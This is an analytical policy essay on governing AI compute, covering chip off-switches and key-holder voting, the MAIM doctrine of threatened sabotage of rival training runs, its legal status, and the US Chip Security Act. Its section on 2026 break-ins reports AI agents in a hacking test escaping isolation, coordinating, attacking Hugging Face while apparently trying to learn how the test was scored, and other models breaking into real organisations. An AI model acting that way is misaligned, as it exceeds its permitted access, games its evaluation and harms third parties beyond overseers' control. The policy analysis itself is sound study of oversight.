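If the owner alone controls the rules, a flexHEG is mainly a way to make believable promises. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each prove that it had trained nothing above an agreed size, and neither could interfere with the other. Petrie and colleagues argue that devices set up only to verify would give states no coercive power they lack today. That holds only if the owner can also refuse updates. But they also suggest that a device may stop working when its owner misses a compulsory update. Whoever signs those updates could then stop the chip by withholding the next one, even if all its rules concern verification.

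If a single government signs the authorizations that chips need to run, a laboratory abroad needs that government's continued approval to use chips it has already bought. Even if the government promised to withhold approval only in an emergency, the laboratory would still have to plan for a dispute, as Germany did for a conflict with the British fleet.

Petrie and colleagues prefer several governments to sign jointly, so that none can use the rules for its own ends. How well this works depends on a detail of the voting. Suppose there are n key-holders and a licence needs k signatures. Any k of them can then keep the chips running, and any

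n − k + 1

of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If five states hold keys and three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to stop the chips. If all five must sign, one refusal does it. Unanimity sounds like the most cooperative rule, but for a chip that stops by default it gives every member an off-switch. A rule that required unanimity to stop the chips would have the opposite effect, because any one state could keep a dangerous project going.

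Authorisers who share control of chips can still treat laboratories differently. In Petrie's off-switch, each licence is tied to a random number from a particular block, so the authorisers can approve one laboratory and refuse the next. They could instead issue a single signed message for all chips, so that either every chip was unlocked or none was. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have to stop its own laboratories too, which would remove most of the competitive reason for doing so. But the authorisers could no longer stop only one reckless project, and an emergency stop would also cut off every harmless user of the same chips.

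Rules that several states control would also bind the most powerful of them, but not permanently, because a country able to make advanced chips could start making them without the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to study when a member would gain by leaving. They found that an agreement is likely to last if members detect cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race to no more than 75 per cent, if the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. At these limits, cheating and staying are worth roughly the same. If staying is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that expects victory to be worth ten times the status quo would cheat under almost any inspection scheme.

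### If someone steals the keys

Anyone who stole an authoriser's signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would make the off-switch useless. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several independent parties, keeping the keys in specialised secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge, but it conflicts with the wish to limit vetoes because each added party can block the licence.

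Using a separate key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key but not reverse it. Petrie would build the matching public key into the chip's circuits so that nobody could alter it, but this also means nobody could replace it after a theft. If a million chips came in ten equal batches, one stolen key would permanently free 100,000 of them, ten times as many as in the training run above.

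Destroying the keys would be worse for ordinary users than stealing them, because no one could issue new licences and the chips would stop working permanently. Storing encrypted copies in several countries would reduce this risk, but each additional copy could be stolen. If a country's hospitals and banks relied on licensed chips, the keys would become a new target for a wartime enemy, which might well prefer to destroy them rather than steal them.

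### A single point of leverage

Ansari regards this as a political objection that better engineering cannot remove. A few states dominate advanced chip production, so a remote lock would give them power over everyone else's computers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, work with the consent of the states they visit and cannot shut down a reactor. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be badly abused. They rely on joint approval to limit the rules to shared dangers, and they consider a list of uses that no later rule could forbid. But no one has worked out in detail which governments would hold keys, or what would happen if one of them stopped responding.

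Most countries would be subject to chip controls run by others. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found AI chips in public cloud data centres in only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. Yet Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, supports building checks into chips. Countries that can't train their own models depend on ones that developers publish for anyone to download, and he would rather have chips verify how people use these models than have governments restrict their release. He wants an international body to supervise the system, and warns that it would have to protect civil liberties.

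His argument is a useful reply because it compares chip controls with the likely alternative. A laboratory that cannot buy advanced chips at all might gain from a locked one. Petrie made the same point in 2024, suggesting that licensing could let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Belfield proposes access to chips as a reward for joining treaty institutions. However, a laboratory that can already buy unlocked chips would be worse off with locked ones.

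### Old chips

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that chips already in use lack these mechanisms, and that many cannot acquire them later because they do not have the right firmware. Old chips will not break soon enough to solve the problem. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators had to replace only about 0.45 per cent a year. Developers are also getting better at combining different types of chip in one training run. A developer could report its new, tracked chips honestly and use old, unregistered ones to exceed the limit.

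Ansari adopts an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls on the chip, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. Counting from spring 2026, the controls would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the chance to impose them could end around 2032, or as late as 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and training becomes easier to spread out. Ma and Forzani note that leading laboratories aim to reach human-level AI within two to five years. If the laboratories come even close to that schedule, the strongest mechanisms will arrive too late for the first systems they were meant to control.

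Defenders of the approach can answer that old chips matter less each year, because new ones are faster and manufacturers sell far more of them. A frontier run in 2032 will probably need more compute than anyone could assemble from chips made in 2024. This argument is fairly strong for the largest runs but weak for a project that stays a few years behind the frontier, because better methods may by then produce a dangerous model with much less compute.

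Some checks work on old chips too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. If a company had secretly moved a tenth of its chips to China, 30 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the moved chips, since 0.9^30 is about 0.04. The bureau would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would have to recognise a chip relabelled with another chip's serial number.

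*The Closing Window* recommends that governments locate existing chip stockpiles now, limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres that officials can find. Small developers could still use advanced chips, but a cloud company could cut them off by closing their accounts, without any special hardware.

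## 2025–2026: threatened sabotage of rival training runs

New chip controls would take years to spread. In March 2025 three Americans described a form of restraint that they thought governments could use at once. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that states can already spy on and wreck one another's AI projects, and that each will threaten to do so before letting a rival get too far ahead. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

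### Why a rival's success and its failure both threaten

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including defences that could make its rivals' nuclear missiles useless. That state might promise to use this power peacefully, but such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

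They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close. But people would supervise very little of the work, so the project might lose control of what it built. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the developer's allies. A government therefore has reason to fear a rival's recursion whether or not it expects the project to succeed.

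Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

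0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney presents this 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. By his definitions, however, the first two steps are enough to produce that delay, so the chance of it is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure also requires the United States to give way.

### The ladder and the steps meant to steady it

The threatened measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that degrades a training run, then to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild measure gives the target a chance to back down, and may show the attacker that nothing harsher is needed.

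Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is realistic because frontier AI is vulnerable. Its data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but it would rather spend the time and money on keeping up with its competitors.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the MAIM standoff will arise by itself but will take deliberate effort to keep stable. It recommends that governments tell each other which AI projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and that they keep refining these terms in talks. It also proposes building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and introducing inspections so that states need not rely on spies alone. States should also avoid hardening their AI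 projects so heavily that rivals take it as a bid for dominance, the paper argues. Delaney lists measures a supporter of MAIM might recommend, including that developers stop short of "level 5" security, the standard meant to withstand the most capable states.

Elsewhere, hardening is the protective measure that least threatens others, but under MAIM a well-secured laboratory becomes a suspect. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to look in and interfere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and doubt that anyone can predict whether projects will stay in that range. A flaw left open for a foreign government may also be open to criminals, and AI that is good at finding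 flaws would let more people exploit it.

### Seeing a project cross the line

A state can sabotage a dangerous AI project in time only if it recognises the danger. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives several reasons to doubt that it would. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these methods don't reveal a better algorithm, which is why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. AI development is also spread over many laboratories, some with several sites, and a government that fears sabotage will hide its progress or lie about it. Espionage is itself a danger, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal it too.

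Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service, or that they might miss a new kind of model until it was too late.

Even a capable intelligence agency could easily raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose it watches 50 large projects, one of which is approaching a recursion. It recognises a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so more than four in five alarms will be false.

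Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the AI race rather than to MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on each other and fear the worst even without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to check their suspicions. Their point about time is good if the forecast is right, but I find the first argument weaker, because under MAIM a government has promised to act on its alarms, so a false alarm can lead to an attack on a cloud service.

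Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this plan is circular, because a state must threaten dangerous projects to win inspections but needs inspections to know which projects are dangerous. Without them, it would have to threaten something it can already see, such as a harmless data centre or property unrelated to AI. The target would call that blackmail and have a strong reason to resist.

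### Where the line lies

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at the recursion itself, for example thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect developers to approach that line gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which has no intermediate stages. An AI system that does a fifth of a laboratory's research this spring might do a quarter by summer and half by winter, and no single month would seem like the time to start a conflict.

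MIRI adds that a recursion is about the latest point at which a line could be drawn, which leaves almost no margin for a slow response. An earlier line, based on what a model can do, would be hard to apply. A model that programs well will usually be useful for AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that, and they often cannot predict its abilities before training or foresee what later refinements will add. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from outside.

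Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts also routinely apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". If talks fail, the target would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

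The comparison with infrastructure offers limited reassurance, because shutting down a power grid is a deliberate act that everybody can see, while a laboratory might drift into a recursion through many ordinary decisions to give its AI systems a little more work. A vague threat can make a nervous government stop early, but a confident government can always convince itself that it hasn't reached the line yet.

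Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which are easier to detect and stop. He also mentions Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *TIME* for an international ban on frontier training, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But an early line has the same defect as the strike on Osirak. The earlier the line is, the more harmless projects cross it and the harder it is to prove what any one of them would have become.

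### Whether delay is enough

Few people doubt that a capable state could damage a training run, but it is less clear whether the damage would last. Developers track training closely and keep earlier copies of the model, so they can often return to a good copy if they discover tampering. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet left intact most of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

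Physical attack has limits too. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to buy time at best, because chips and methods would keep improving during any pause and developers could eventually pass the old frontier without a giant data centre.

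Delaney acknowledges opposing arguments, including that computing power is still highly concentrated and that defending it would itself slow the leader. A government that merely suspects tampering might also refuse to trust its own model with military work, which would deny it much of the advantage it was racing for.

Deterrence does not require certain success, only a bad enough bet for the target. Suppose superintelligence is worth V to a government, the project costs c, stopping is worth nothing either way, and sabotage succeeds with probability p. Continuing is worth (1 − p)V − c, so the threat deters only if

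p > 1 − c/V.

If the prize is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the saboteur also imposes a punishment K, beyond the loss of the project. The condition becomes

p > (V − c)/(V + K),

and a punishment as large as the prize brings the figure down to 45 per cent. This is roughly Abecassis's worry in numbers. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it costly even if it works. Denial is usually the calmer kind, but sabotage is probably too unreliable for denial alone. MAIM would then have to threaten things other than AI, and that is where the risk of a general war lies.

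A related objection from RAND is that a government has little reason to obey the threat, since obeying means giving up its project and defying it only risks losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. If rivals react most strongly to a recursion, the state has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. Hardening its project instead would take money and time, and others would learn from its refusal to negotiate what sort of government they are dealing with.

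This is a sensible defence of a more modest policy, but it concedes a lot, because if a regime only slows a determined state, others must still decide what to do when that state keeps going. Hendrycks and Khoja say that others could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", presumably those on the upper part of the ladder.

### Escalation and the reward for striking early

A threat is believable only if carrying it out would not be a disaster for whoever made it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the Americans expect that, they will treat a Chinese threat to sabotage American training runs as a bluff, possibly wrongly.

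Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better security could make matters worse. Frontier projects may soon use AI to find and repair their own security weaknesses. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, a government would have only missiles left, and might fire them at the wrong building because its rival had hidden the real project. They do not reject deterrence on this ground, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

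Hendrycks and Khoja see the escalation ladder as the remedy, since small early steps show how worried a government is while it can still negotiate. This works as long as the milder steps remain effective. If a project is secure against everything short of bombing, a worried government must either bomb it or do nothing.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, under which neither side gains by attacking first. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it may be able to block all later attacks, so its rival has to act while it still can. Each side knows this and might attack first because it expects to be attacked. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

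Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to copy MAD. It relies on disrupting a project beforehand rather than on retaliation, so it works even if the victim never learns who did it. They also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They see this risk as a reason to keep projects vulnerable.

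A government confident that it could still stop a rival next month has no need to attack today. That confidence lasts only while the rival remains vulnerable, so the pressure to strike is greatest when the rival starts to protect a data centre with concrete or move staff to a secret site. Israel reasoned in much the same way before it bombed the Osirak reactor, but in this case two nuclear powers could reason that way about each other.

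### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. Because he doesn't expect either to trust a bare promise, each would also watch the other closely, stay near the frontier, and make its society and AI industry hard to disable, partly through dispersal and concealment. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on a more resilient AI industry and is meant to avoid disrupting American progress.

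Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM disagree mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, with large gains in some fields long before others, and years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery changes the military balance. In that case, no single advance would give one country command of the rest, so none would be worth starting a war over. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a short lead into dominance within months, the promises he proposes would probably be broken just when they were needed.

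Whether a state races also depends on what it believes its rival will do. In one of their payoff tables, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each of two states 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state therefore gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. With these payoffs, reassurance can work, provided each side can check it. Threats could work too, though a threatened government may conclude that the other side is already racing.

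Resilience also has the weakness of hardening in general, which is that it leaves a reckless laboratory free to carry on.

### Deterrence, pre-emption or prevention

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as deterrence, which fits the threat of sabotage but not the act, which the paper calls "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemption", and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But preemption means acting against an imminent attack, and a model that might later give a rival dangerous powers is only a capability. The comparison with Iran does not help, given how lawyers judged the strikes of June 2025. Two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, used the plainer term "preventive attack" in the title of a 2025 working paper on its risks, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

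Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that threatening to sabotage its project is self-defence. Their argument is persuasive when a project's leaders have announced that they mean to dominate. But a laboratory may want superintelligence for medicine or money, and to outsiders its work would look much the same as a bid for dominance.

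The language of self-defence fits loss of control even less well, because a reckless project, like a badly run reactor, may endanger the whole world without attacking anybody. The case for stopping it could still be overwhelming, but it would have to rest on evidence of the danger rather than on a right to repel an aggressor.

Sabotage can also give the saboteur an advantage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favour of MAIM, includes "maintain strategic advantage" and "restrict the ambitions of rivals" among its aims. A state that disables a rival's project while continuing its own is itself pursuing dominance. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China did this. He thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. A saboteur's willingness to accept such limits is the best evidence it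 could offer that its motive is defensive.

### What international law permits

The most widely used guide to the law of cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. It is not legally binding, and governments dispute parts of it. On espionage, the least severe kind of operation, the experts found that international law does not forbid cyber spying in itself, although such spying nearly always breaks the target country's law.

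Sabotage may also violate sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. The experts agreed that a state violates sovereignty if its cyber operation causes physical damage in another country, and broadly agreed that it does so if the operation forces the owner to replace parts. They could not agree about operations that leave the equipment intact, which would include corrupting a training run without damaging the chips. Governments also disagree. France treats any state cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty, while Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can breach.

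The rule against intervention fits better. A state breaks it by using coercion to control a choice that international law leaves to another state, such as its economic policy. The threat "Stop your AI programme or we will disable it" is close to a textbook example. The announcements that might make MAIM more stable also make it easier to call unlawful, because they include the demand that silent sabotage lacks.

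A cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. A missile strike on a data centre is force under any interpretation. Because the United Nations Charter also prohibits threats of force, threatening the actions at the top of the ladder may violate it even if no state carries them out. The exception is self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Most of the Tallinn experts accept a version of the last-window theory, which is looser than the *Caroline* test but still far from covering a training run.

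States may also take countermeasures, acts that would normally be unlawful but that answer another state's breach of its obligations. The conditions are strict:

- The other state must already have committed the breach. A countermeasure cannot anticipate one.
- The aim must be to make that state comply, and the measure must end when it does.
- The injured state should normally demand compliance and give notice first, except in urgent cases.
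- The measure must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and short of force.

MAIM fails the first condition today because no general rule of international law forbids a country from training a powerful model. Even if one did, the victim would have to show that a state was responsible for a private laboratory's actions. Secret sabotage also makes it hard to meet the notice requirement. A treaty limiting training runs could help meet the first condition, since a breach would be a wrongful act against the other members.

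The best legal argument for MAIM is probably the plea of necessity, which does not depend on anyone else's wrongdoing. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A runaway superintelligence would surely be a grave peril, but proving that it is imminent raises the same problems with observation. The plea is also unavailable to a state that helped to create the danger, and a government whose own laboratories are in the race would have difficulty showing that it had not.

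### Companies have no such defence

A company cannot use any of these arguments, because only states can invoke self-defence, countermeasures and necessity under international law. An American laboratory that deliberately disabled a rival's cluster would be subject to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. The act covers computers abroad if they affect American commerce. It exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but not a firm that believes its competitor is about to cause a global catastrophe. Britain's Computer Misuse Act would also apply to an attack with a connection to Britain.

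The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have relaxed the American rule for victims of hacking by letting them enter an attacker's computer to identify the culprit or interrupt an attack. Congress did not pass it. The bill would not have let victims destroy someone else's data, and it applied only after an intrusion, so a laboratory could not have relied on it merely because a rival was training a model. A laboratory that planned to carry out Yudkowsky's pivotal act by these means would be planning a crime in most of the countries where it intended to act.

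### The break-ins of 2026

No state has been publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a frontier training run. This is weak evidence that none has, since both the attacker and the victim might keep quiet. The nearest public case involved an insider at the Chinese company ByteDance, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company also said that press reports of the damage were greatly exaggerated. Although the culprit had been identified, outsiders could not establish how much damage he had done to the project.

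In 2026 AI systems themselves began to break into other organisations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is about an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably a swarm of its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

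Anthropic had disclosed its own cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

These incidents bear on MAIM because they show that AI agents can get into a working AI company without a human operator directing the attack. A state that wanted to use agents that way would know it had worked before. However, none of the incidents was sabotage of training, and nobody has shown that a government or a company ordered them. They also do not show that agents could damage a well-defended training run, or do it precisely enough to send the intended message.

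They also worsen the problem of false alarms. If the agents had entered a Chinese laboratory in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have faced an intrusion from an American company with no explanation for at least a week, because OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents. Under international law, the United States would probably not have been responsible for an attack it had neither ordered nor controlled, and American prosecutors might have struggled to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended it. A government that had announced it would respond to sabotage of its AI projects would have had to decide what to do before it knew whether anyone had ordered or intended the attack.

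## 2025–2026: the dispute over tracking exported chips

In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist, described a plan for regulators to make exported AI chips report their location and to stop any chip without a valid export licence from starting up. Foster thought Nvidia's chips already had most of what was needed for tracking, but that the startup lock would be harder to build.

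Foster and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May. Before exporting a chip, chipmakers would have to include technology to verify its location, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Republican senator Tom Cotton had introduced a companion bill, also called the *Chip Security Act* (2025), in the Senate a week earlier. Foster's plan combined monitoring chips with disabling them, while the bill covers only monitoring, at least on its face. Much of the later argument has been about whether the bill really leaves out disabling.

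### The smuggling evidence

Supporters rely mainly on evidence that chips are getting past the existing export controls. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also cites a news report that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling route. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

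Several criminal cases fit this pattern. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going to DeepSeek. By December, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, American prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to send China more than $160 million of Nvidia processors. The Super Micro indictment, which alleges the use of dummy servers, followed in March 2026. New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* values the chips in recent American cases at billions of dollars, but it is a weak source for that total, which depends on which cases are counted.

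The bill gained most from the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the company says it obeys export law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly believed that she worked for China. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, but by then members of both parties wanted tighter controls.

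Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 Nvidia had softened its position, telling *MIT Technology Review* that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has.

Nvidia's point about the total is reasonable, since a billion dollars was about 2 per cent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. But at an illustrative price of $50,000 a chip, a billion dollars would buy 20,000 chips, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Smuggling on that scale could affect what a single laboratory can train, even though it adds little to China's national supply.

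### A year of amendments

The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. The May 2025 text from the office of its main House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). A July version let exporters use on-site audits or company certifications instead of electronic tracking (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). An August version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to a year.

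The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, but accounts of the vote conflict. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2026) confirms that the committee ordered the bill reported, with amendments, but gives no count. *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists the same figure as a recorded vote on its *Chip Security Act* page. However, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. The 42–0 figure is probably right. House committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the day, which might explain the difference.

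The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as more than a way to enforce existing law. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he says he wants assurance that chips will not reach the Chinese military, but also that the bill "is about winning the AI Arms Race". The second aim gives foreign buyers some reason to doubt that the tracking is aimed only at smugglers.

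### What exporters would have to do

On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Act in that bill with minimal changes, though Congress had not yet passed it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

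The June text sets deadlines for the Commerce Department, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

- Within 210 days, report to Congress on which mechanisms would work and what they would cost.
- Within 270 days, propose regulations.
- Within one year, issue a final rule and require a security mechanism on covered exports.
- Within two years, study possible improvements, and repeat the study annually for three more years.

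The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. These are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds. Timed replies to a landmark server would qualify, as would periodic audits or attestations that every chip is accounted for. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

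The final rule "may" require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They could therefore have to file a report without any evidence of smuggling, for example if a broken network connection was not fixed in time.

The Secretary could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply this information. Shavit's inspection scheme needed a similar register. The June text does not limit the bureau to using the register to catch smugglers, so officials could also consult it when deciding which foreign laboratories should get more chips. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the bill to increase the number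 of export licences the government denies.

The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, and they are easier on American companies abroad. A firm with its headquarters in the United States can attest to its own chips if the Secretary accepts that it controls them securely, while a foreign firm can do so only if the Secretary decides that it is reliable. The security reason for this difference is that American companies are easier to prosecute, but a Malaysian cloud company may have to accept electronic tracking when an American competitor in Malaysia can sign an attestation instead.

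### Could the later study lead to a kill switch?

The June text ends with several limits on how to interpret it. It may not be read "to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The Act also cannot be read as an order to require physical hardware changes for location checks.

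By using the word "direct," the clause rules out reading the Act as an order to install kill switches, but it does not forbid the Secretary to choose them. Another line preserves all the Secretary's other powers under export law.

Critics fear that the later study could bring back a lock. The study has to examine methods that prevent "tampering, disabling, or other manipulating" of chips, which would protect the owner as well as the regulator. But it also has to examine any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and making chips run only with a valid licence would fit that description well. The Secretary then has up to two years after completing the study to require an improvement identified in it.

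Other parts of the text support a narrower reading. The improvements are supposed to apply to mechanisms for detecting diversion, and a lock does not detect anything. The study must estimate any loss of performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the Secretary must give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. A chipmaker's lawyer could cite all of these provisions against a proposed kill switch.

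But the lawyer might struggle to get a court hearing, because Huizenga's text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual federal rules on public comment and court review. The text does require consultation, but that is not a substitute for court review.

On the wording alone, the critics are right that the study could still lead to a requirement for remote disabling, though fairly slowly. If the Act became law in December 2026 and the Secretary used all the time allowed, a requirement based on the first study could come as late as December 2030. It would apply when somebody exported a chip or transferred it abroad, so the Secretary could not use it to put a lock on a chip that stayed with its owner in a foreign data centre. A Secretary determined to have a lock might also try to make it a condition of export licences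 under existing law. The Act's larger contribution would be to pay for the research and create the register.

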